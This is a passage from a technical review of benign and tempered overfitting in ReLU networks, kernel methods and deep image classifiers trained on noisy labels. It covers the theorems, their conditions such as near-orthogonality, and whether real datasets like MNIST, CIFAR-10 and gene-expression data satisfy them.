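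Their two-layer ReLU networks have bias terms, so each neuron computes φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ). The best possible rule outputs a positive number everywhere, and the clean test error is the share of inputs on which the network's output is not positive.

### One dimension

Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. If training ends at a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, the clean test error is proportional to η once n is large.

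The proof bounds the error using the gaps between neighbouring examples. With η = 0.1, about 8.1% of the examples have a wrong label and a correctly labelled neighbour on each side. The network outputs −1 at such an example and +1 at the next one to the right, and it is linear in between, so it is wrong on half of that gap. These gaps make up about 8.1% of the interval, so the error is at least about 4%. Between two neighbours that are both labelled +1, the network stays positive, because going below zero would require a larger norm. Such gaps cover 81% of the interval, so the error is at most about 19%.

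More data cannot reduce this error. Each gap shrinks like 1/n, but the number of wrong labels grows like n, so the total length of the damaged gaps stays the same. One-nearest-neighbour classification has a clean test error of about η for much the same reason.

For KKT points that need not be local optima, the bounds are much further apart, from a multiple of η⁵ to a multiple of √η. The lower bound comes from runs of five consecutive wrong labels, since the network must be negative throughout at least one of the four gaps in such a run. The upper bound comes from classical capacity theory, since the labels change sign only on the order of ηn times along the interval and the networks at KKT points have a capacity of the same order. Neither result depends on the number of neurons, provided there are enough to fit the data.

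In regression, the effect of overfitting can depend on how one measures the error. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* cites a result by Joshi, Vardi and Srebro that overfitting in minimum-norm networks with one-dimensional inputs is tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error.

### Many dimensions

Now suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with d at least of order n² up to logarithms. A new input is nearly orthogonal to all the training inputs, and therefore to the neurons' weight vectors, which are combinations of them. Each neuron then receives little more than its own bias term, and the output is close to the constant

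a₁φ(b₁) + a₂φ(b₂) + … + aₘφ(bₘ).

Overfitting is benign if this constant is clearly positive. A large margin favours a positive constant because the network can then fit the labels with a smaller norm. Take 1,000 exactly orthogonal inputs of length 1, of which 100 have the wrong label −1. Without bias terms, one neuron can fit the 900 correct labels and another the 100 wrong ones. A neuron that gives an output of size 1 on k such examples adds at least 2√k to the squared norm, so the total is 60 + 20 = 80. With bias terms, one neuron can output +1 everywhere and add only 2 to the squared norm. A second neuron then lowers the output to −1 on the 100 wrong examples, which adds 4√100 = 40. The total is 42 instead of 80.

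The network also predicts well, because the second neuron typically changes the output on a new input by no more than about 20/√d. With d = 10,000 this is 0.2, too little to make an output of +1 negative.

Kornowski and colleagues prove that the clean test error falls exponentially as d grows if η is below some constant and training ends at a KKT point with a nearly minimal norm. The squared norm can be larger than the minimum by a factor of order 1/√η. They need fixed output weights and much stronger assumptions to cover every KKT point. The dimension must be at least of order n⁴m⁴, and η at most of order 1/m². With m = 50 neurons, the noise rate η could be at most 0.04% even if the constant in that bound were 1. They attribute the dependence on m to their method of proof.

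Their experiments support this view. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples with noise rates from 5% to 50%, for 20,000 passes through the data, and repeated each run ten times. Every network fitted all its labels. At low d the clean test error was roughly proportional to η, and it fell gradually towards zero as d grew relative to n. Networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons behaved almost identically on 500 examples in 250, 2,000 and 10,000 dimensions, all far below n² = 250,000. Adding a third layer or training five times as long made little difference. At noise rates near 50%, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. At exactly 50%, no method could do better, because the labels carry no information.

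### Why a network without bias terms can fail

Kornowski and colleagues prove that, on the same task, a two-neuron network without bias terms does no better than guessing if it fits at least one label of −1, because its clean test error is then at least one half. To output −1 anywhere, the network needs a neuron with a negative output weight. This leaves at most one neuron that can make the output positive, and that neuron is active on only half of the sphere.

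Adding neurons does not remove the problem. For exactly orthogonal training inputs, Kornowski and colleagues construct KKT points with a clean test error of at least 1/2 − 1/2ᵏ, where k is the number of wrong labels. This bound is 49.9% for ten wrong labels. The minimum-norm bias-free solution in the example above, with a squared norm of 80, also fails, because it has only two active neurons. A theorem that covers all KKT points, or even just the maximum-margin solution, therefore cannot guarantee benign overfitting here.

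Yet the leaky ReLU networks of Frei and colleagues overfit benignly without bias terms, because their data form two opposite clusters. The networks' decision boundary is linear and passes through the origin, so x and −x always get opposite labels. This suits opposite clusters, but when every true label is +1, such a boundary is wrong on exactly half of the sphere.

A bias term adds the missing signal. It is equivalent to an extra input coordinate fixed at 1, which acts as a mean vector shared by the whole class. For inputs of length 1, this coordinate is as large as the rest of the input combined, whereas it was negligible in the worked example.

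### Benign overfitting with d proportional to n

Kornowski and colleagues left open what happens in fixed dimensions above one, and when d grows more slowly than n². Karhadkar, George and colleagues made progress on the second case in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024). They again consider symmetric clusters, and their theorem requires d to exceed only a constant multiple of n, rather than the n² log n needed for near-orthogonality.

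The data model is essentially that of George and colleagues, with a share θ of each input's squared length along the label's direction v and the rest in noise perpendicular to it. Exactly k = ηn of the training labels are wrong. Gradient descent on the hinge loss trains the input weights of a leaky ReLU network, with slope γ for negative inputs. Up to constants, the theorem makes three requirements:

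- d is at least of order n;
- k is at most of order γ²n;
- θ is at least of order 1/k.

The network then fits all the labels after a finite number of steps, and with high probability its clean test error is at most exp(−Cγ²d/k), where C is a constant.

The signal has to be strong. In the worked example with n = 100 and d = 10⁷, ten wrong labels give 1/k = 0.1, which corresponds to a squared length of μ of about a million, while near-orthogonality fails above about 100,000. The ordinary ReLU networks of George and colleagues left the wrong labels unfitted even at weaker signals, but a leaky neuron never switches off, so it can keep learning from those examples. The first version of Karhadkar and colleagues' paper required a signal share of only about 1/n, but its error bound was weaker, of the form exp(−Cd/n).

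If θ is below a small multiple of γ³/d, the network still fits all the training data, but its clean test error is at least 1/8. The theorems don't cover signals between these two levels.

### A large margin instead of near-orthogonality

The proof replaces near-orthogonality with a weaker property of the matrix whose rows are the n noise vectors. If d is at least a constant multiple of n, all the singular values of this matrix lie between two positive constants. Any combination of the noise vectors then has the same length, up to a constant factor, as if they were orthogonal. For n = 1,000 and d = 10,000, this factor lies between about 0.7 and 1.3. Yet these vectors are far from nearly orthogonal, since each one's absolute inner products with the others add up to about eight times its squared length. Near-orthogonality depends only on the absolute values of the inner products, so it misses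 the cancellation between positive and negative ones that the singular values reflect.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, w = av + z, where z is perpendicular to v.

1. **A cheap solution exists.** Setting a = 1/√θ gives every correctly labelled example a margin of 1. The noise directions can then correct the k wrong ones. The squared norm is of order 1/θ + k, which is of order k because θ is at least of order 1/k.
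2. **Training finds a solution that is nearly as cheap.** For the network, gradient descent ends with margins of at least 1 and a norm within a constant factor of the linear maximum-margin classifier's, after adjustment for the width. This factor is proportional to 1/γ.
3. **Ignoring the signal would cost too much.** A classifier that hardly used v would have to fit the n − k correct labels through their noise, which takes a squared norm of order n. If k is a small enough share of n, this contradicts step 2.
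4. **The signal outweighs the memorised noise.** On a new input, the signal contributes an amount of order 1. The memorised noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of ‖z‖/√d, or about √(k/d). The signal is therefore about √(d/k) standard deviations from zero, which gives an error of the form exp(−Cd/k).

The proof applies to any training method that fits the labels with weights whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest norm of a linear classifier that fits them. Karhadkar and colleagues call this property approximate margin maximisation. The method does not have to reach the exact maximum-margin solution, or even a KKT point.

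### Why a fixed ratio leaves some error

In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study a linear classifier on the cluster model when d/n is a constant above 1 and the signal strength ‖μ‖ is at least of order √(log n) times the standard deviation of the noise. The clean test error of the maximum-margin solution tends to zero as n grows if all labels are correct, but if a constant share of them is wrong, the error stays above a positive bound that does not depend on n.

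Their proof averages the wrongly labelled examples in one class. A slightly simpler version uses both classes, which changes only a constant. It multiplies each of the ηn wrongly labelled inputs by its true label and averages the results. If the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, this average is μ plus a noise vector of length about √(d/(ηn)). A classifier w of length 1 that fits the wrong labels must give this average a negative output, so ⟨w, μ⟩ is at most √(d/(ηn)), however long μ is. A new input has noise of standard deviation 1 along w, so the clean test error is at least the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −√(d/(ηn)).

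This minimum can be very low. With d = 2n, it is about 1.3% if 40% of the labels are wrong, but about four in a million if 10% are wrong. The actual error can be considerably higher because the argument uses only one consequence of fitting the wrong labels.

The two theorems agree on how the error depends on the data. Karhadkar and colleagues also prove a lower bound for their network, exp(−Cd/(γk)), with a different constant C, if enough labels are wrong. Since k = ηn, all these bounds have the form exp(−C · (d/n)/η). If d/n and η are constant, this is a positive number, as Wen and colleagues found. It tends to zero if d/n grows without bound, however slowly, or if d/n is constant and the share of wrong labels η shrinks to zero as n grows. Karhadkar and colleagues call the overfitting benign because a large enough d/n makes the error arbitrarily small. By the definitions of Mallinar and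 colleagues, overfitting at a constant ratio and noise rate is tempered, even if the remaining error is too small to measure.

The table compares the results so far, ignoring constants in the conditions.

| Result | Classifier | Dimension d | Clean test error with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornowski and colleagues | ReLU with bias terms, local optimum | 1 | Proportional to η |
| Wen and colleagues | Linear, maximum margin | A constant multiple of n | At least a positive constant |
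| Karhadkar and colleagues | Leaky ReLU, gradient descent | At least of order n | Between exp(−Cd/(γηn)) and exp(−C′γ²d/(ηn)) |
| Kornowski and colleagues | ReLU with bias terms, nearly minimal norm | At least n², up to logarithms | Tends to zero |

When the ratio d/n is constant, the damage comes from fitting the wrong labels rather than from their presence in the data. Wen and colleagues prove that the same linear classifier's clean test error tends to zero if training stops early enough. After one pass with very small steps, the classifier's weights are still close to the sum of each label times its input. With such a strong signal, this sum predicts well and does not fit the wrong labels.

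For deep networks, *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) gives a result that does not require the input dimension to be very high or very low. The networks have binary weights and neurons with two possible outputs, and the true labels come from a small network of the same kind. The smallest network that fits the noisy labels overfits in a tempered way, and so does a typical network drawn at random from the larger ones that fit. The proof shows that about H(η) · n weights are enough to fit the labels, where H(η) is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per example needed to record which labels are wrong. For η = 0.1, that is about 470 weights for 1,000 examples. The result covers fitting networks chosen by size or at random, but gradient descent may find different ones.

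### Constant dimension and growing samples

If d stays constant while n grows, the training inputs fill the space more densely, and every wrongly labelled input has close neighbours with correct labels. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (February 2026) proves that smoothness then makes interpolation harmful. It measures a function's roughness by its Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of the function and its derivatives up to some order s, each averaged with an exponent p. The theorem applies to regression when s lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, such as s = 2 for d = 3 and p = 2.

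Take any function that fits the noisy labels exactly and whose norm is at most B times the smallest possible. Once n is large enough, its excess error is at least a constant times B^(−pd/(sp−d)), with high probability. For d = 3, p = 2 and s = 2, the exponent is −6, so doubling B lowers the guaranteed error by a factor of 64 but never to zero. The proof has three steps:

1. A function made of one separate bump per example fits all the labels. This limits how large the smallest norm can be.
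2. A constant share of the examples have a badly wrong label and no neighbour closer than about n^(−1/d), the typical spacing.
3. Around most of these examples, the function cannot return to the correct value within a small fraction of that spacing, because its norm would be too large. Each damaged region has a volume of order 1/n, and there are of order n of them, so together they cover a constant share of the space.

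This is the same argument as in one dimension, with balls in place of gaps. It also shows that a harmless interpolating function would need spikes much narrower than the spacing between examples, which would make its norm far larger than necessary.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues had already built such functions in *Mind the spikes* (2023). They study kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of identical bumps, one centred on each training example, with a shape set by the kernel. For common kernels in constant dimension, they prove that overfitting is harmful whenever the learned function fits a constant fraction of the noise and its norm is not much larger than that of the smoothest interpolating function, even if the learned function does not itself interpolate. The same holds for the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks, so very wide networks that stay close to their starting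 weights do not overfit benignly in constant dimension.

Their remedy is to add to a smooth kernel a very narrow one of height ρ. If the examples are further apart than the narrow kernel's width, it affects each example only at its own position. The weights α that fit the labels y then solve

(K + ρI)α = y,

where K contains the smooth kernel's values between all pairs of examples and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression with the smooth kernel alone, which deliberately leaves some of the noise unfitted, solves exactly the same equation. The smooth part of the prediction is therefore the ridge solution, and the narrow spikes supply the remainder, ρα, at the training points. With n = 1,000 examples in two dimensions, the required width is about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with a spacing of about 0.03. The spikes cover about 0.1% of the area, so new inputs rarely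 land on one. If ρ falls slowly enough as n grows, the excess error tends to zero.

Haas and colleagues conclude that whether overfitting is benign depends on smoothness, not dimension. Their result is consistent with the Sobolev theorem because the norms of the spiky functions exceed the smallest possible norm by a factor that grows without limit.

In a neural network, a tiny, rapid oscillation in the activation function plays the role of a narrow kernel. Haas and colleagues added a sine wave with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a frequency of 100 to the ReLU, then trained networks of 20,000 neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points but predicted badly between them. The modified network fitted them with sharp spikes and had almost the lowest possible test error. Removing the sine wave after training left a smooth curve close to the true function.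 With so few points, the experiment is more a demonstration than a test, and the proof covers only infinitely wide networks.

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, achieve the same effect in finite-width networks with the ordinary ReLU by changing the starting weights instead of the activation. Nearly all neurons start out active only on a tiny cap of the sphere around a random point, and the caps shrink as n grows. These neurons fit the noise near individual training points, while the few remaining neurons, which start with Gaussian weights, learn the smooth function. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere and bounded labels, both the training error and the excess error tend to zero under gradient flow and stay small however long training continues.

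In five or more dimensions, a width of order n⁸, up to logarithmic factors, is sufficient if the true function is smooth enough. For 1,000 examples, that is about 10²⁴ neurons. The training time grows like n³. Park and colleagues computed the infinitely wide limit of such a network rather than training a finite one. They did this in three dimensions, where the excess error fell from about 14% of the noise variance with 250 examples to about 0.6% with 4,000. They leave open whether a network could develop such localised neurons during training, from starting weights that do not depend on n.

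## Do real datasets satisfy these conditions?

Standard image datasets fall far short of near-orthogonality. Orthogonal separability holds approximately for a few classes of simple pictures. Gene-expression datasets have few samples and many variables, which favors near-orthogonality, but their variance is usually spread too unevenly across directions to satisfy it.

### More pictures than coordinates

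For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the proofs require d to be of order n² log n. The table uses a constant of 1. The sizes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020), and the size of an ImageNet picture (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) comes from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

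| Dataset | Coordinates d | Training pictures n | Largest n that d allows | d needed for all n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 60,000 | 16 | 40 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 30 | 27 billion |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 1.28 million | 171 | 23 trillion |

A constant of 1 is lenient, because the earlier derivation gave 4c², which is 36 for the linear maximum-margin classifier. With a factor of 36, the three datasets could have only 3, 6 and 34 pictures. Even 171 pictures would leave most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes without an example.

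All three datasets also have more pictures than coordinates, by factors of about 77, 16 and 8.5. So the theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues does not cover them either, even though it needs d to be only a constant multiple of n.

This conclusion holds whatever the pictures look like. Rescale n pictures to length 1 and write all their cosines in an n × n matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. This sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared cosines. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by n shows that, on average, the squared cosines between one picture and all the others add up to at least n/d − 1. Absolute cosines are at least as large as squared ones, so their average sum is at least 75 for MNIST, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 7.5 for ImageNet. Near-orthogonality needs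 this sum to be far below 1, which no preprocessing can achieve without adding dimensions or removing pictures.

### Intrinsic dimension

A small enough subset would meet this size requirement, but it could still fail the other conditions because real images don't vary equally in all directions. Researchers often summarize this structure by the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe how the data vary locally.

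Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours. In a region of dimension r, the number of points within a given distance grows like that distance to the power r. The tenth-nearest neighbour is therefore about 10^(1/r) times as far away as the nearest one, which is 3.2 times for r = 2 but only 1.1 times for r = 25. Using between 3 and 20 neighbours, they found intrinsic dimensions of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs with BigGAN, varying only ten of its 128 inputs, and obtained estimates close to 10.

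They also tested whether the number of pixels affects learning by resizing generated pictures of two dog breeds to between 16 and 256 pixels per side and training a ResNet until it fitted the training set. The number of examples needed for a given test error hardly changed with the size of the pictures, but it rose with their intrinsic dimension. Repeating pixels doesn't change the cosines between pictures, so the larger pictures were no closer to being orthogonal.

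Other methods give quite different numbers. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to MNIST pictures of the digit 1. Seven gave values between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26 on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that varied only in the camera's position (two coordinates) and the lighting (one).

The estimates disagree partly because pictures differ in contrast, and hence in vector length. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, generated Gaussian data of dimension 70 and multiplied each example by a random factor. An established estimator then gave a dimension of 23, while their corrected version gave 67. On ImageNet pictures of koalas, equalising the contrast raised the established estimator's estimate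 from 25 to 72.

Data with a low intrinsic dimension can still be nearly orthogonal. For example, a picture with a single white pixel on a black background is described by two numbers, the pixel's row and column, yet any two such pictures with the pixel in different places are exactly orthogonal. Together, these pictures span as many dimensions as there are pixels. Near-orthogonality depends instead on whether the data lie close to a flat subspace with few dimensions.

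Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*. For each class, they put all the images into one matrix and counted how many singular values account for 99% of its norm.

| Dataset | Singular values needed per class | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 115–155 | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 40–80, with one exception | 784 |
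| CIFAR-10 | 60–120 | 3,072 |

They describe the dimension of a class in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 as "on the order of 10¹", which here means tens rather than ten.

If the 5,000 training pictures of a CIFAR-10 class lay exactly in a 120-dimensional subspace, we could replace d by 120 in the bound on cosines. The absolute cosines between one picture and the rest of its class would then add up to at least 5,000/120 − 1, or about 41, on average. The true sum could be much larger, because the bound assumes that the pictures vary equally in all 120 directions.

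### Lengths and angles

The near-orthogonality condition of Frei and colleagues also contains the factor q, the largest squared length divided by the smallest. In the simulation with dimension 70, the logarithms of the lengths had a standard deviation of about 0.25, within the range Huang and colleagues found across 17 classes of centred pictures. If the lengths of 1,000 pictures vary this much, q is about 26, which makes the condition at least 26 times as strict as for pictures of equal length.

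Huang and colleagues also measured the angle at a picture between the lines to two of its nearest neighbours. In a densely sampled region, this angle averages 90°. If the three pictures are orthogonal vectors of equal length, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle is 60°. It is smaller if the neighbours are shorter than the central picture, for example about 50° if they are a quarter shorter.

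| Class | Range of dimension estimates | Average angle |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 3 | 15–20 | 67° |
| MNIST, digit 7 | 12–15 | 66° |
| CIFAR-10, bird | 16–34 | 51° |
| CIFAR-10, cat | 18–33 | 54° |
| ImageNet, koala | 21–45 | 54° |
| ImageNet, butterfly | 22–59 | 52° |

The angles for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are consistent with orthogonal pictures of unequal length. Equalising the contrast of the koala pictures raised their angle to 62°, close to the angle expected for orthogonal pictures of equal length. So even within one class, a picture's nearest neighbours are about as far from each other as from the picture, which means the data do not fill the space densely.

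These angles do not establish near-orthogonality, because they depend only on differences between pictures. Adding the same vector to every picture would leave the angles unchanged but could make all the inner products large. Even when each inner product is small, many of them can add up to a large sum. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Pope and colleagues report the cosines between the pictures themselves.

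### The signs of inner products between images

Raw pictures are not orthogonally separable, because pixel values are never negative and so nearly every inner product is positive. The cosines are also usually large. If every pixel were an independent random number between 0 and 1, two pictures would have a cosine of about 0.75, even though they would share only their average brightness.

Subtracting the average picture allows negative inner products, but a training set centred on its own average can never be nearly orthogonal, whatever its dimension. The centred pictures add up to zero, so the inner products of one picture with all the others add up to minus its squared length, and their absolute values add up to at least its squared length. Subtracting an average computed from other pictures avoids this exact cancellation.

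Min, Zhu and Vidal checked orthogonal separability on MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They subtracted the average image and plotted the cosine between each pair of 500 centred images. The cosine was likely to be positive for images of the same digit and negative for images of different digits. They concluded that the condition holds approximately, but did not report how many of the 124,750 pairs had the wrong sign.

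They then trained a network with 50 hidden neurons, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. Unlike in the theorem, each neuron's input and output weights did not have to start balanced. The trained neurons still formed three groups, one for each digit. The average input weights of each group resembled the average picture of its digit, and the output weights pointed roughly in the predicted directions. The features also lay almost entirely along three directions.

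The theorem for more than two classes has a stricter requirement, which these digits clearly violate. With three classes, any two pictures of the same digit must have a cosine above 0.82. One direction per digit would then capture at least 82% of the squared length of its pictures, and three directions would describe the whole dataset with a relative error of at most 43%. Min, Zhu and Vidal found an error of about 61% for the original pictures. The network behaved as predicted even though the data did not meet the theorem's conditions, which supports their view that the stricter requirement is unnecessary in practice.

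The same 61% also implies that the digits are far from nearly orthogonal. The three strongest directions account for 63% or 39% of the variance, depending on whether the 61% refers to lengths or squared lengths, respectively. The effective dimension D is then at most about 8 or 20, so a typical cosine is at least 0.22. If all 784 pixels varied equally, 16 pictures could satisfy the near-orthogonality condition. Among 16 of these digits, however, one picture's absolute inner products with the others typically sum to more than its squared length.

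### Gene-expression data

Medical researchers often measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. With 10,000 genes, the n² log n rule allows 50 patients, so, unlike with MNIST, the size of such a dataset does not rule out near-orthogonality.

Genes do not vary independently. *Distance-based classifier by data transformation for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models* (2017) examined six well-known gene-expression datasets. In five of them, the first few eigenvalues of the covariance matrix were much larger than the rest. If the direction of greatest variance accounts for a share p of the total variance, the effective dimension is at most 1/p². With a share of 20%, it is at most 25, however many genes the researchers measure.

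A few strong directions need not make overfitting harmful. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) study minimum-norm linear regression using a standard approximation for its error. Each direction with variance λ gets a weight λ/(λ + κ), where κ is chosen so that the weights add up to n. Let v be the sum of the squared weights, divided by n. Fitting noise of variance σ² then adds σ²v/(1 − v) to the error. They prove that adding k directions changes v by at most 3k/n, however large the variances of those directions are.

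In the earlier example with a million coordinates, ten directions hold 99% of the variance, so the examples are far from orthogonal. With n = 1,000 examples, the ten strong directions have weights of almost 1, and each weak direction has a weight of about 0.001. The squared weights add up to about 11, so v is about 0.011 and the noise adds only about 1.1% of its variance to the error.

*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* gives a similar condition for classification, and its results suggest that benign overfitting needs data with a few strong directions and very many weak ones. Gene-expression data could have this structure, but the full image datasets cannot in their raw form, because each image has fewer coordinates than the dataset has images.

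The largest eigenvalues, which the gene-expression study reports, are not enough to tell whether overfitting could be benign on a gene-expression dataset. In the regression formula, v depends most on the directions with variances close to κ and hardly at all on those with variances far above or below it. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues construct two covariance matrices whose difference shrinks to zero relative to their size. With one matrix the noise does no harm in the limit, while with the other it adds about 17% of its variance to the error. We would have to measure the variances of the many weaker directions accurately, which is hard with a few dozen patients.

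### Features inside trained networks

Features learned by a network can satisfy the conditions better than the original images do. *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (2024) trained deep networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an objective called MCR², which spreads out the features of the whole dataset while keeping those of each class compact. The learned features were nearly orthogonal between classes and highly correlated within each class.

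The classes are nearly orthogonal to each other here, but the examples within a class are not. Xu and colleagues used the same objective on CIFAR-10 and report that the 128-dimensional features of each class lie close to a subspace of about ten dimensions. The figure of ten dimensions per class seems to come from this result. With the 1,000 pictures per class in their experiment, the absolute cosines between one example and the rest of its class must add up to at least about 99 on average.

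The features come much closer to orthogonal separability. If ten class directions are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting their average makes the cosine between any two of them −1/9, the limit for ten classes. Features within a class still vary, so the cosines of some pairs may have the wrong sign. Neither study reports how many do.

The network used the labels to produce these features, so their orthogonal separability is partly a result of training. The theorems could describe a new classifier trained on the features, but they do not explain how the network learned the features from pixels. MCR² also rewards this arrangement directly, so other networks may learn features with less separation. None of these studies tests either condition on text embeddings, which many classifiers use as inputs.

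### When the condition fails but the effect remains

Near-orthogonality and orthogonal separability are sufficient conditions. If a dataset violates them, the theorems don't apply, but benign overfitting may still occur for another reason. The MNIST network above is one example. Similarly, in the simulations of Kornowski and colleagues, the clean test error was already falling at dimensions far below n².

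Frei and colleagues tested one of their predictions on CIFAR-10, which they describe as "not high-dimensional". For nearly orthogonal data, they had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights reduces the stable rank of the weight matrix to at most a constant in the first step and keeps it there. When they trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 using the default starting weights of the software library TensorFlow, the stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller starting weights, it quickly fell to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit, that is, to fit details that do not help on new pictures. Small starting weights therefore reduced the stable rank even without near-orthogonality.

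Another of their conclusions cannot hold on the full dataset. On nearly orthogonal data, a leaky ReLU network fits all labels, including wrong ones, with a linear decision boundary. Suppose we divide CIFAR-10 into two classes, such as animals and vehicles, and flip 5,000 of the 50,000 labels at random. A classical counting formula limits the number of ways hyperplanes through the origin can divide n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 this number is below 2^16,700, but there are more than 2^23,400 ways to choose the 5,000 wrong labels. A linear classifier can therefore fit the labels for almost none of these choices.

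Any network that fits them must separate the pictures with a curved boundary. If its overfitting is still benign, the flat-boundary mechanism can explain this only if it operates on the network's learned features instead of on pixels.

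## Do deep networks trained on real images overfit benignly?

Deep networks trained on real images do not seem to overfit benignly in the strict sense. When they memorise wrong labels, their clean test error stays above the best possible level, even with much more data. But recent experiments suggest that large, deep networks trained until they have memorised every wrong label often do little or no worse than if training had stopped earlier. The two findings are compatible because the first compares the final network's error with the best possible error, while the second compares it with the error of the same network earlier in training.

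### Earlier evidence: error that grows with the noise

The main evidence that image networks are tempered comes from a 2022 experiment by Mallinar and colleagues. They sorted eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles and flipped up to half of the training labels. They trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels in every layer, for 60 epochs without weight decay or dropout, until it interpolated. They repeated this for increasing n and averaged three runs.

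For each n they plotted the clean test error against the label noise rate η. They define the noise profile as the limit of this curve as n grows. If a method overfits benignly, its profile stays at the Bayes error for every η below one half. For the Wide ResNet, more wrong labels led to more test errors, and the curves settled well above zero as n grew. Results were similar for the same network on all ten classes and for a VGG-19 network on CINIC-10, a larger dataset, although the VGG-19 result comes from a single run.

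The profiles approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so each extra percentage point of wrong labels added about one percentage point of clean test error. One-nearest-neighbour classification has the same slope, and Mallinar and colleagues could not explain why deep networks share it.

Their theory of kernel regression predicts less harm. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like 1/i^α with α > 1, the excess squared error tends to (α − 1)σ², where σ² is the noise variance. For the kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks, α − 1 is 1/r, where r is the intrinsic dimension of the data. With r = 20, which is within the range Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, the excess error would be only 5% of the noise variance. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that classification is more sensitive to noise than regression.

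Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. When they chose the stopping epoch by cross-validation, the clean test error approached zero as n grew, even with many wrong labels. The same networks trained to interpolation had a roughly linear noise profile. However, an early-stopped network leaves wrong labels unfitted, so its success is not benign overfitting. The experiments also cannot reach the limit of infinite n, because real datasets are finite.

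### Earlier evidence: training past the best epoch

Also in 2022, Wen and colleagues used a criterion that is easier to check. They called overfitting benign if validation performance does not drop while the network fits more training examples. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs met this criterion. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and its validation loss reached its lowest point partway through and then rose.

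They suspected a combination of label noise and too few parameters. Some ImageNet pictures have wrong labels or show several objects. A ResNet with roughly ten million parameters has about ten parameters per ImageNet picture, compared with about 200 per CIFAR-10 picture.

To test the effect of noise, they flipped 10% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained the ResNet-18 again. Validation accuracy now rose and then fell, and it fell more sharply with more noise. To test the effect of size, they fixed the noise rate at 20% and widened a 16-layer Wide ResNet in steps, up to four times its basic width. Widening barely changed the accuracy at the best epoch but raised it at the last epoch, so it reduced the harm from training too long.

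This agrees with the trend in their theorem, but the theorem does not explain it. The theorem is about the input dimension d of a linear classifier, and widening a network does not change d.

### Test loss that falls twice

In some of these runs, accuracy recovered after its initial fall. This is called epoch-wise double descent: the test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. Kubo, Uda and Iida studied it over much longer training in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026). They changed 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels to another class and trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers, using Adam with a very small learning rate.

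The deepest network went through three phases:

- **Up to epoch 100:** it learned only the correctly labelled pictures.
- **Epochs 100 to 7,000:** it began to fit the wrong labels, and the test loss rose.
- **Epochs 7,000 to 100,000:** it fitted the wrong labels well, and the test loss fell again.

The two shallower networks trained for a million epochs and fitted the wrong labels about equally well, but their test loss never fell a second time. Memorising the noise is therefore not enough to produce the second improvement.

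Kubo and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden layers. For each class, they computed the cosine between the average activations for correctly and wrongly labelled pictures. In the two deeper networks, this cosine fell as the networks learned the wrong labels, especially near the output. When these networks classified a new picture correctly, its activations resembled those of correctly labelled training pictures. This suggests that the networks process the wrongly labelled pictures they have memorised partly along a separate path. But the network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well as the deepest one and still showed no second improvement.

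In the deepest network, one neuron in the second hidden layer became far more active than the others at about the time the test loss started to fall. Kubo and colleagues propose that this neuron compresses the pictures and frees the rest of the network to memorise noise. The only evidence for this is the timing and the neuron's response to different classes, because they did not remove or alter the neuron.

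They call the final state benign overfitting, but the second fall in test loss shows only that the network improved on its own earlier state, not that its error came close to the lowest possible one. The fall came so late that a short experiment can mislead, because at epoch 7,000 the deepest network seemed to be getting steadily worse.

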